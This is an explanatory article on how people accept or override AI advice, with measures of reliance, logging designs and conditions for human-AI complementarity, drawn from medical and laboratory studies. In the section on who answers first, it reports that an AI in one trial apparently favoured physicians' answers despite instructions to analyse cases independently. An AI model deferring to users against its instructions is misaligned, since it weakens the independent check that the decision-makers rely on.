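# When people accept or override AI advice, and how this decides whether a human-AI team beats either partner alone

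## Accepting and overriding AI advice

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person decides whether to accept or override it. For example, a doctor may see an AI's reading of a scan before making a diagnosis, and a bank employee may see a recommended decision on a loan application. Since the person and the AI both make mistakes, the pair's accuracy depends on which recommendations the person accepts.

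In German breast-cancer screening, for example, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and if either sees something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to call her back for tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to read with an AI system. The system tags scans that look clearly unsuspicious as "normal", and radiologists see the tag before they read. For the most suspicious-looking scans, the system shows nothing until the radiologist has finished reading. If the radiologist found nothing, an alert then marks the suspicious region, and the radiologist can keep or change the first reading.

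Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their reading after 1,077 of them. Doctors later diagnosed cancer in 204 of these women, but not in the other 873. Radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts, which may have spared some healthy women a needless recall and missed tumours in others. Eisemann and colleagues could not tell which rejections were correct when they published, and planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up. Radiologists also overrode some of the AI's "normal" tags by sending 8,032 tagged scans to a conference, and 20 of those women had cancer.

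### The four outcomes

A person accepts AI advice when their final decision matches it, whether or not they already agreed with it, and overrides the advice when their final decision differs. The advice can be correct or incorrect, so every decision has one of four outcomes. In the German data, the 204 cancers were found by accepting correct advice and the 20 by overriding incorrect advice.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all four outcomes in an experiment with a known right answer for every case. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking price in a listing was reasonable or too high, and showed them the verdict of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right in exactly 75% of them. As shares of all decisions, the outcomes were:

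| | Advice correct (75%) | Advice incorrect (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 54.2% (right decision) | 15.3% (wrong decision) |
| Person overrides | 20.8% (wrong decision) | 9.7% (right decision) |

The right decisions add up to 63.9%. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting everything. They overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and about two in three of those overrides threw away a correct answer. The researchers excluded car dealers and professional appraisers, so the numbers say little about experts. The arithmetic is general, though: on a yes-or-no question, an override gains a right answer if the advice was incorrect and loses one if it was correct. (With more than two options, a person can reject a wrong answer and still pick another wrong one.)

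It follows that the share of advice a person accepts does not settle how accurate the decisions are. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work through an example with ten yes-or-no decisions and an AI that is right in seven of them. The user accepts seven recommendations and overrides three. Depending on which seven, the user ends up in one of these rows:

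| Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | Correct advice overridden | Incorrect advice overridden | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 40% |

Each step down the table replaces one correct recommendation with an incorrect one among the seven that the user accepts. This makes two more decisions wrong, because the user accepts one more error and overrides one more correct answer. Accepting all ten recommendations would give 70% accuracy, and overriding all ten would give 30%. Picking the seven at random gives 58% on average, because 4.9 of the seven accepted recommendations are correct and 0.9 of the three overridden ones are incorrect. So a user who can't tell which recommendations are wrong loses 12 points on average by overriding three instead of accepting all ten.

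Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, applies these definitions to each decision. Schoeffer and colleagues instead use the overall rate, so that a user over-relies by accepting a larger share of the advice than the share that is correct, and under-relies by accepting a smaller one. Their definition is easier to apply because it needs only the AI's average accuracy, not a verdict on each case, but it can miss errors. The user in the bottom row of the table accepts 70% of the advice from an AI that is right 70% of the time. By the overall rate, this user neither over-relies nor under-relies, despite making three errors of each kind and scoring 40%. The decision-by-decision definition is therefore more useful for questions about accuracy.

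### Complementarity and augmentation

A team can be better than the person alone, better than the AI alone, or both. Let H be the person's own judgement, A the AI's, F the final decision and X the truth. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, define synergy, their preferred word for complementarity, by two inequalities that must both hold:

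Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X)

Complementarity means that the final decisions are right more often than both the AI's answers and the person's own. Augmentation is the weaker condition that the final decisions beat the person's own, Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X), even if the AI alone would have done better. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, between "complementary team performance" and "intelligence augmentation". Schoeffer and colleagues, however, speak of complementarity whenever the team beats the AI alone, even though such a team could do worse than an excellent human expert.

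In a randomised trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians written cases based on real patients. Other doctors graded their diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had written the answers. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the opinion of a customised GPT-4 first, and 82% when they answered first and then consulted it. The AI alone scored 87% (the abstract gives 90%). So the AI augmented the physicians, but the trial gives no evidence of complementarity. It also does not show that physicians using the AI did worse than the AI alone, because the AI's score is based on 30 graded responses and its lead over those physicians was not statistically significant.

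A human-AI team can meet the formal standard for complementarity, which is based on average performance, without its human member being much good at catching the AI's errors. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which 1,621 people answered questions about the sentiment of texts or about logic, some alone and some with AI advice. On average, the teams beat both the people working alone and the AI. But on every question that the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. The gains came almost entirely from people accepting the AI's answer when it was right.

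### Reliance and trust

Researchers use the term "reliance" for the behaviour of accepting or overriding advice. Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole, usually measured with questionnaires. Many studies have used the words interchangeably, but Schoeffer and colleagues argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Someone short of time may follow a system they distrust, and a confident expert may override a system they trust. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which features of the task changed how much people relied on advice but not how much trust they reported.

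People can even act against their own reading of a case. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study, trainee doctors put breast images into a diagnostic category and then chose how to manage the patient. The experimenters sometimes showed them a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees chose the right category despite the wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Observing trainees' decisions is therefore a better way to measure their reliance on AI than asking about trust in a questionnaire.

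### Who answers first

In an advice-first design, the person sees the advice before deciding. In a judgement-first design, the person records an initial judgement, then sees the advice and can revise that judgement. The German screening system combines the two designs, since radiologists see the "normal" tag before reading and the alert only afterwards.

A switch means giving up one's initial judgement for the AI's differing answer, and only a judgement-first design records switches directly. The used-car experiment was advice-first, so if a participant accepted the advice, nobody can say whether they already agreed or gave up a different answer. With advice-first data, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) had to infer switches by comparing people who received advice with a control group who did not. This limitation is probably why judgement-first designs are more common in the laboratory. Raees and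 Papangelis found them in 20 of their 22 experiments, and advice-first designs in only four (some papers used both). Schoeffer and colleagues object that many workplaces never ask for an independent human answer before the AI's appears, and that people who have written down an answer may cling to it.

There is some evidence for that last worry. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Radiologists who recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often than those who saw it first, whether or not it was right, and rarely revised an answer when the AI disagreed. Because the advice-first group also accepted more incorrect advice, they gained only slightly in accuracy, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Order also mattered to shoppers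 in *First Impressions* (2026). An AI summary swayed them more when it came before other customers' reviews than when it came after, while the reviews had the same influence in either position.

It is less clear which order produces better decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, overall scores did not differ significantly, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. However, the arms differed in more than order. In the judgement-first arm, the AI received the physician's answers along with the case, and the transcripts suggest that it favoured those answers despite instructions to analyse the case independently.

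### Why a person keeps the decision

People are usually kept in the decision to catch the AI's errors, as a "last line of defense" (a phrase quoted by Schoeffer and colleagues). Another reason is that in medicine or criminal justice, a human professional is responsible for the outcome. People may also have information that the AI lacks. Hemmer and colleagues give the example of a radiologist, who can talk to the patient and consult the medical record, while the AI has only the image.

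Some evidence suggests that people often fail to catch AI errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. On those mammograms, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Human review that fails this often offers little protection, although the experimenters had first built up the system's credibility with ten correct suggestions in a row.

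The German study allows a rough estimate of what human checking adds in routine work. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had looked at the scans that the AI tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, compared with the 17.6% they observed, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower instead of 2.5% lower. By that estimate, radiologists found a few more cancers by overriding "normal" tags, but they also made many more recalls. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman, which accuracy figures don't measure.

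### Three views of how to treat advice

One view is that users should judge each piece of advice, accepting it when it is correct and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers call this ideal appropriate reliance, and in the ten-case example it is the only way to reach 100%. This is hard for users, who must recognise the AI's errors on questions they may not be able to answer themselves.

A second view is that users should defer to whichever partner is more accurate overall. With the AI in the example, a deferring user would score 70% every time, giving up the chance of 100% and avoiding the risk of 40%. Most versions allow rare exceptions when the person can see a fact that makes the algorithm's prediction wrong. The psychologist Paul Meehl called these "broken leg" cases.

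The third view is that the person should judge each case without AI advice. The AI judges the same case separately, neither sees the other's answer, and a rule settles any disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* argues for this kind of independent aggregation. Keeping the judgements separate protects the person's from the AI's influence, but the outcome then depends on whether the rule picks the right answer when the two disagree.

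## Recording and measuring acceptances and overrides

Each of these views depends on how often people switch to correct advice, how often they switch to incorrect advice, and how often they would have been right alone. To measure these, researchers need a record of every decision and a method for calculating rates from the records. Both steps are easy to get wrong, and the same behaviour can look like heavy or light reliance depending on which cases the analyst counts.

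### What a log should contain

For each case, a usable log records the person's initial judgement, the AI's advice, the final decision and the correct answer. It should also identify the user, since the same people usually decide many cases, and ideally include the user's confidence and the time taken. Most laboratory studies collect these data with the judge-advisor system, a procedure from research on human advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to identify the features the explanation highlighted, as a check that they had read it. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again.

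Confidence matters because advice can change it without changing a person's answer. A dermatologist whose confidence that a mole is malignant falls from 95% to 55% after the AI disagrees has responded strongly but has not switched. *Beyond AI advice* split the slider answers from two of the experiments it reanalysed at the midpoint, so a move from 52 to 48 counts as a change of answer but a fall from 95 to 55 does not.

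The correct answer is often the hardest item to get. In the X-ray experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, a finding counted as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 other radiologists had marked it. The panel members often disagreed, partly because the researchers had picked difficult images, so some of the "errors" in such a log are probably defensible readings.

### The eight patterns

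The initial judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, so every case falls into one of eight patterns. Campagner and colleagues counted the patterns in seven experiments with clinicians. In one of them, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans before and after seeing the output of a simulated AI:

| Initial judgement | Advice | Final decision | What the person did | Name in Campagner and colleagues | Knee scans |
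|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a shared right answer | Beneficial reliance | 947 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Abandoned a shared right answer | Detrimental under-reliance | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept a right answer against incorrect advice | Beneficial self-reliance | 202 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Switched to incorrect advice | Detrimental over-reliance | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Switched to correct advice | Beneficial over-reliance | 46 |
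| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Kept a wrong answer against correct advice | Detrimental self-reliance | 238 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a shared wrong answer | Detrimental reliance | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Abandoned a shared wrong answer | Beneficial under-reliance | 1 |

The names can mislead, because "beneficial over-reliance" means switching to correct advice, while most authors keep "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice.

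The radiologists and the AI disagreed in 507 of the 1,548 decisions, and the radiologists switched in only 67 of them. Their accuracy rose from 76% to 77%, while the AI alone scored 80%. The gain was so small because the radiologists kept 238 wrong answers that the AI would have corrected.

On a yes-or-no question, a person and an AI that are both right, or both wrong, have given the same answer. People rarely abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed, and the knee radiologists did so in 12 of 1,041 such cases. But in an experiment with colonoscopy videos, 418 of 8,008 cases fell into the two "abandoned" patterns, by Campagner and colleagues' counts. The design may explain this. *Beyond AI advice* reports that the doctors diagnosed 504 clips without advice and then, at least two weeks later, diagnosed the same clips with it. Some of them may simply have judged a clip differently on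 another day. (They could also answer "uncertain", which counted as wrong.) Some apparent switches to the AI's answer may therefore have had nothing to do with the AI, so an initial judgement is most informative when made in the same sitting as the final decision.

When a task has more than two possible answers, the log should include the answers as well as whether they were right, because the person and the AI may give different wrong answers.

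### What an advice-first log leaves out

If people give no initial judgement before seeing the advice, the eight patterns can only be recorded as four outcomes. The knee radiologists accepted correct advice 993 times, keeping their initial answer 947 times and switching 46 times. Had they seen the advice first, the log would contain only the total.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider this the main disadvantage of measures that use only the advice and the final decision. They add that there is an ethical difference between a person abandoning a right answer because of AI advice and a person who would have been wrong anyway.

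To infer switches in its advice-first experiments from a control group without advice, *Beyond AI advice* used this formula for each case:

estimated switch rate = (share of unaided people who disagree with the AI − share of advised people who disagree with it) / share of unaided people who disagree with it

If 40% of unaided people and 25% of advised people disagree with the AI about a case, the estimated rate of switching to the AI's answer is 15/40, or 37.5%. Where no unaided people disagreed, the researchers entered a rate of zero. Nobody could have switched in those cases, so counting them as zero probably makes people look more stubborn than they were.

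Fogliato and colleagues used another method. Their system put a red flag on a finding when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Findings just below and just above this threshold should look much alike to a radiologist, so a jump in how often radiologists marked them suggests that the flag influenced the radiologists' decisions. Radiologists who saw the advice first marked 20% of the findings with an AI confidence of 55–59% and 48% of those with 60–65%. Those who made their own judgement first marked 25% and 40%. The method needs no initial judgement, but it measures influence only near the threshold and can't identify which decisions the flag changed.

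### How recording a judgement changes behaviour

Asking people for a judgement before they see the AI's advice adds their unaided answer to the log, but may make them less willing to follow the advice. In Fogliato and colleagues' judgement-first group, eight radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers. That equals about 5% of the number of answers on which they and the AI had differed. When the AI flagged a finding, they marked it as present 65% of the time, compared with 71% in the group that saw the advice first.

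Schemmer and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened in their judgement-first experiment, where people seldom switched. They add that people who have already worked through a case are better prepared to question the advice, so they call their measurements an approximation of real behaviour. Judgement-first measurements may understate how much the same people would rely on an AI that showed its answer immediately.

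Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's advice also takes time, at least on quick tasks. In *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), participants averaged 9.9 seconds per decision when they had to answer before seeing the recommendation, 5.0 seconds when they saw it immediately and 4.6 seconds when they worked alone. The veterinary radiologists took about three minutes per image in either design, but their speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

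### Two users and one hundred cases

An invented log shows how the measures differ. Ana and Ben each decide the same 100 yes-or-no cases, first alone and then with advice from an AI. Alone, they give the same answers and are right in 70 cases, while the AI is right in 80. Neither changes an answer that matches the AI's.

| Before the advice takes effect | Cases | Ana's final decision right | Ben's final decision right |
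|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 82 |

Ben beats the AI and Ana does not. Ana's overrides correct seven of the AI's errors but reject eight of its right answers, while Ben's correct eight errors and reject six right answers.

The simplest measure of their behaviour is the acceptance rate, sometimes called adherence or the agreement fraction, which is the share of all final decisions that match the advice. Ana accepts the AI's answer in the 70 cases where she already agreed with it and switches to it in 15 more, 12 times to correct advice and three times to incorrect advice, so her acceptance rate is 85%. Ben switches 14 times to correct advice and twice to incorrect advice, so his rate is 86%. The two rates barely differ, although one user makes the AI's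 answers worse and the other improves them.

The switch rate is the share of disagreements between the person and the AI in which the person takes the AI's answer. It is 50% for Ana and 53% for Ben. This doesn't distinguish them much better, because the rate ignores whether the advice was correct.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore split the disagreements into two groups. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the advice, out of those where the initial judgement was wrong and the advice was correct. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person keeps the initial judgement, out of those where it was right and the advice was incorrect. Both run from 0 to 1, and someone who handled every disagreement perfectly would score 1 on each.

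| Measure | Formula | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | final decisions matching the advice / all cases | 85/100 = 85% | 86/100 = 86% |
| Switch rate | switches / disagreements | 15/30 = 50% | 16/30 = 53% |
| Relative AI reliance | switches to correct advice / cases where only the AI was right | 12/20 = 60% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Relative self-reliance | right answers kept / cases where only the person was right | 7/10 = 70% | 8/10 = 80% |
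| Hit rate (HR) | switches to correct advice / disagreements where the advice was correct | 12/20 = 60% | 14/20 = 70% |
| False-alarm rate (FAR) | switches to incorrect advice / disagreements where the advice was incorrect | 3/10 = 30% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Discrimination, d' | z(HR) − z(FAR) | 0.78 | 1.37 |
| Response bias, c | −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)] | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Neither of Schemmer and colleagues' measures means much alone. Someone who ignored the AI completely would have a relative self-reliance of 100% and a relative AI reliance of zero, while someone who always switched to the AI's advice would have the reverse.

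### Discrimination and acceptance tendency

The last four rows of the table come from signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise. *Beyond AI advice* applies it to disagreements, with correct advice as the signal. On a yes-or-no question, the hit rate equals relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate equals one minus relative self-reliance.

The theory assumes that each piece of advice gives the user an impression of how likely it is to be correct. These impressions vary from case to case along two bell curves, one for correct advice and one for incorrect advice, and the average is higher for correct advice. The user switches whenever the impression passes a threshold. Discrimination, d', is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. If d' is zero, correct and incorrect advice look the same to the user. The response bias,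 c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages. The user is reluctant to switch when c is positive and ready to switch when it is negative.

The function z in the formulas turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For Ana, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.30) is −0.52. Her d' is the difference between them, 0.78, and her c is half their sum with the sign reversed, 0.14. Ben's c is almost the same, so under this model his advantage comes from better discrimination, not from a different readiness to switch.

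Keeping the two numbers separate is useful because the problems they measure need different remedies. Under the model's assumptions, Ana could score about 81 and beat the AI without getting better at spotting its errors. She would only have to switch to the AI's answer much more readily (with a c of about −0.9), since it is right in two-thirds of their disagreements.

Analysts need to check which event a study treats as the signal. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) counts a corrected error as a hit and a changed true statement as a false alarm. Applying that convention to Ana's log would leave d' unchanged but reverse the sign of c, so a positive c would mean a readiness to accept.

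### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, one of whom they later excluded. For each of 16 hotel reviews, participants judged whether it was genuine or fake, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

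| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The explanations raised relative AI reliance, but only just significantly (p = 0.05), and had no significant effect on relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced under-reliance without simply making people accept more advice, right or wrong. They also take the 71.9% in the verdict-only group as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice.

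That second reading is doubtful. People kept 71.9% of their right answers against incorrect advice, so they gave up 28.1% of them, almost the same rate as the 29.6% of wrong answers they gave up for correct advice. The d' calculated from these averages is only about 0.04, so the high self-reliance seems to reflect a general reluctance to switch. In the group with explanations, d' is about 0.23, which is better but still low. The knee radiologists looked even more self-reliant, keeping 91% of their right answers against incorrect advice, but they also kept 84% of their wrong answers against correct advice.

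### Numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who first estimates 30, sees advice of 50 and settles on 40 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if they had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted it fully. On a yes-or-no question only 0 and 1 are possible, so the average weight over disagreements is the switch rate, which is 0.50 for Ana and 0.53 for Ben.

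The measure is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the formula divides by zero, and when the two are nearly equal, a tiny adjustment produces a very large weight. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, dropped the cases where the two were equal and found an average weight of 0.51. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment on forecasting, shows how much the method of calculation can change the result. A single model fitted to all rounds gave advice from a "personal AI" a weight of 0.55. The average of the participants' own weights was only 0.41, after the researchers had excluded rounds in which the advice was less than five units from the initial estimate and limited every ratio to between 0 and 1. The single model gives more influence to rounds in which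 the advice was far from the initial estimate.

The weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the advice was good. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, participants moved towards the AI's estimate whether this would improve their own or make it worse.

### What researchers usually report

The review by Raees and Papangelis shows how little researchers agree on which measures to use. Of its 22 experiments, 16 report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, ten relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Eight report under-reliance, eight the acceptance rate and eight the switch rate, while only one uses the weight of advice. Measurement across the field is probably poorer than these figures suggest, because the review left out studies that measured only accuracy, acceptance or switching.

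Even studies that report the same measure may define it differently. Ana's over-reliance could be any of three numbers:

- 65%, if it is the share of all incorrect advice that she accepts (13 of 20)
- 30%, if it is the share of her right initial judgements that she gives up for incorrect advice (3 of 10)
- 10%, if it is the number of those harmful switches divided by all disagreements (3 of 30), the definition in the review's appendix

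A percentage for over-reliance is therefore hard to interpret, or to compare between studies, unless the authors state what they divided by.

Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, and that seven used simulated AI. Most of the experiments measured reliance as a fixed quantity, although people may change how they rely on an AI as they see it succeed and make errors.

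### Errors of analysis

A high acceptance rate can occur without trust or influence, though it is often mistaken for a sign of them. In the invented log, someone who never looked at the AI's advice would still "accept" 70% of it by giving the same answers. The problem is worse when findings are rare. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the AI flagged only 11% of the possible findings, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have agreed with it 89% of the time, as often as the judgement-first group did.

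Pooling agreements with disagreements also distorts the signal detection measures. Over all 100 cases, Ana accepts 72 of 80 correct recommendations and 13 of 20 incorrect ones. These rates give a c of −0.83, which suggests that she accepts advice very readily, but her c in disagreements is slightly positive. Pooling can also produce a positive d' for someone who ignores the AI. Such a person would match 60 of its 80 correct answers and 10 of its 20 incorrect ones, giving a d' of 0.67 that reflects knowledge of the task rather than an ability to judge advice.

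Another error is to count many decisions by one person as if they came from many people. Fogliato and colleagues collected about 25,000 final answers from only 19 radiologists, each with their own habits, so they grouped the answers by radiologist when calculating margins of error. The usual correction divides the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are. If 50 people make 20 decisions each and ρ is 0.1, their 1,000 decisions carry about as much information as 345 independent ones.

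*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) handles both problems well in one of its analyses. It keeps only the 206 trials in which a participant's initial answer differed from the AI's, groups them by the 27 participants, and accounts for whether each answer was correct. Excluding the other trials leaves a small sample. The researchers tested whether the link between people's initial confidence and their use of the AI's answer differed between two forms of support. They found no significant difference, but their estimate was so imprecise (an odds ratio between 0.56 and 1.59) that a substantial difference could exist.

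The better the AI, the fewer errors there are from which to measure how people respond to them. Ana's relative self-reliance of 70% is based on ten cases, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. Ben's lead on this measure is a single case. To tell a true rate of 70% from one of 80% reliably, a researcher would need around 290 such cases per user, or about 2,900 decisions each at the rate in this log. (This assumes the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.)

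Small counts can also make d' infinite. If Ben had kept all ten of his right answers, his false-alarm rate would be zero, and z(0) is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard correction that adds half a case to each count and one to each total. Ben's false-alarm rate would then be 0.5/11, or 4.5%, and his d' would be about 2.2 after the same correction to his hit rate.

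Because AI errors are scarce, experimenters often select extra ones. The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate overall, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that it was right about only half of them. This gives better estimates of how people respond to wrong advice, but it makes the accuracy figures a poor guide to how the team would perform in normal use. The participants' 56.3% accuracy is not evidence that they could beat the AI on an ordinary set of reviews.

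### Logs from deployed systems

Outside the laboratory, people's decisions often determine whether the correct answer is ever known. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

In the German mammography study by Eisemann and colleagues, the log of the AI's alerts is unusually good because it contains an initial judgement, the AI's differing advice and a final decision. Radiologists switched after 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts (48%), and 204 of those switches led to a cancer diagnosis. But when the study appeared, nobody knew how many of the rejected alerts were correct, so the switch rate could not show how often radiologists were right to override the AI.

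The hit rate and the false-alarm rate both depend on how many rejected alerts pointed to a real cancer, which is unknown. If none did, the radiologists accepted every correct alert and 43% of the incorrect ones, which would be excellent discrimination. If the rejected alerts pointed to cancer as often as the accepted ones did (19% of the time), the radiologists accepted 48% of both kinds and showed no discrimination. The log alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities. The planned follow-up should help, although a cancer found two years later may not have been visible on the original scan. Having other experts re-examine a random sample of rejected alerts would give an earlier, rougher answer.

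The same study's log contains no initial judgement for scans that the AI tagged as "normal", so we can't tell from it whether a radiologist who passed a tagged scan would have done the same without the tag.

Laboratory studies avoid missing answers by using cases whose correct answers are known, but this limits which cases they can include. One skin-cancer experiment in *Beyond AI advice* used only lesions that a biopsy had confirmed as melanomas or harmless moles. Doctors mostly biopsy lesions that worry them, so such a collection probably contains few moles that they would dismiss at a glance.

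A code editor can easily record whether a programmer accepted an AI assistant's suggestion, but not what the programmer would have written without it. The programmer may also accept a suggestion and then rewrite half of it, and several versions of the code may work. Raees and Papangelis note that most reliance measures assume a fixed right answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting, and that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for generated text and code.

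## When a team can be more accurate than both partners

A log of the initial judgement, the advice, the final decision and the correct answer for each case is enough to work out whether a team beat both of its members. Most cases in the log do not affect this comparison, and Campagner and colleagues prove an exact condition for the team to beat both members, based on the few patterns that do.

### Correct and incorrect overrides

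Suppose a person never abandons an answer that the AI shares. The final decision is then right when both are right and wrong when both are wrong. These cases add the same amount to the scores of the person, the AI and the team, so any difference between the scores comes from the cases in which only one partner is right.

If the user switches to the AI's answer in such a case, the team has given the AI's answer and can't score differently from it. If the user overrides the AI, the team gains a right decision where the AI was wrong and loses one where the AI was right. Therefore:

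team's right decisions − AI's right decisions = correct overrides − incorrect overrides

In the comparison with the person, it is the overrides that cancel, because the final decision is then the person's own answer. Only the switches count:

team's right decisions − person's right decisions = switches to correct advice − switches to incorrect advice

The team beats the AI exactly when correct overrides outnumber incorrect ones, and it beats the person exactly when beneficial switches outnumber harmful ones. Complementarity requires both conditions, which Campagner and colleagues call Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction, respectively.

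In the invented log of 100 cases, Ana got 79 right with the AI's advice. That was one fewer than the AI's 80, because she made seven correct overrides and eight incorrect ones. It was nine more than the 70 she got right alone, because she made 12 beneficial switches and three harmful ones. If she had accepted the AI's answer in two of the eight cases she incorrectly overrode, she would have got 81 right, more than either she or the AI did alone.

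A user can meet the condition without catching most of the AI's errors. Someone who overrides the AI three times in 1,000 cases and is right twice meets it, although the team then gets only one more case right than the AI would alone. The condition is easier to check when one partner is known to be more accurate, because a team that beats the stronger partner also beats the weaker one. Only the overrides need checking if the AI is stronger, and only the switches to the AI's answer if the person is.

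### How much discrimination is enough

The same condition can be written with the hit rate (HR) and the false-alarm rate (FAR), the shares of correct and incorrect opposing advice that a user switches to. Let a be the share of all cases in which only the AI is right, and h the share in which only the person is right. The team beats the AI if

h × (1 − FAR) > a × (1 − HR)

and beats the person if

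a × HR > h × FAR

If a user can't tell correct advice from incorrect advice, the two rates are equal. If both equal s, the team's accuracy is the person's accuracy plus s times the AI's lead, so it always lies between the two partners' accuracies. A user who keeps their answer whenever the AI agrees with it therefore needs some discrimination to achieve complementarity, however much advice they take.

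How selective a user must be depends on how often each partner is right when the other is wrong. In the 100-case log, only the AI was right twice as often as only the person was. To beat the AI, a user's rate of keeping their own right answers must therefore be more than twice their rate of rejecting correct advice. Ana kept 70% of her right answers and rejected 40% of the correct advice, so she fell short. Ben kept 80% and rejected 30%, which was enough to beat the AI.

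The test for beating both partners is stricter than appropriate reliance as Campagner and colleagues formally define it. Their definition requires the user to take correct opposing advice more often than not, and to resist incorrect opposing advice more often than not. Ana does both, taking 12 of 20 correct pieces of opposing advice and resisting seven of ten incorrect ones, but she is still less accurate than the AI.

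A fixed rule can also separate right advice from wrong without anyone examining the advice. Campagner and colleagues discuss a rule they call diagnostic skepticism, which reports a disease only if both partners do. Imagine 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and two partners who each judge 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy correctly, with unrelated errors. Each partner alone is right 800 times. Under the rule, the team finds only 64 of the 100 ill patients but clears 864 of the 900 healthy ones, so it is right 928 times. The team beats both partners because most disagreements in this population are over healthy patients, whom the rule clears. But few hospitals would want the rule, because it misses 36 ill patients, while each partner alone misses 20.

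### When users abandon a shared answer

Real users sometimes reject an answer that they and the AI both gave. Campagner and colleagues' last theorem proves the general condition, which adds a penalty for this. The penalty is the number of shared right answers that the user abandoned minus the number of shared wrong answers that the user abandoned for right ones. The team beats the AI if, when the user and the AI disagree, correct overrides exceed incorrect ones by more than the penalty. It beats the person if beneficial switches exceed harmful ones by more than the same penalty.

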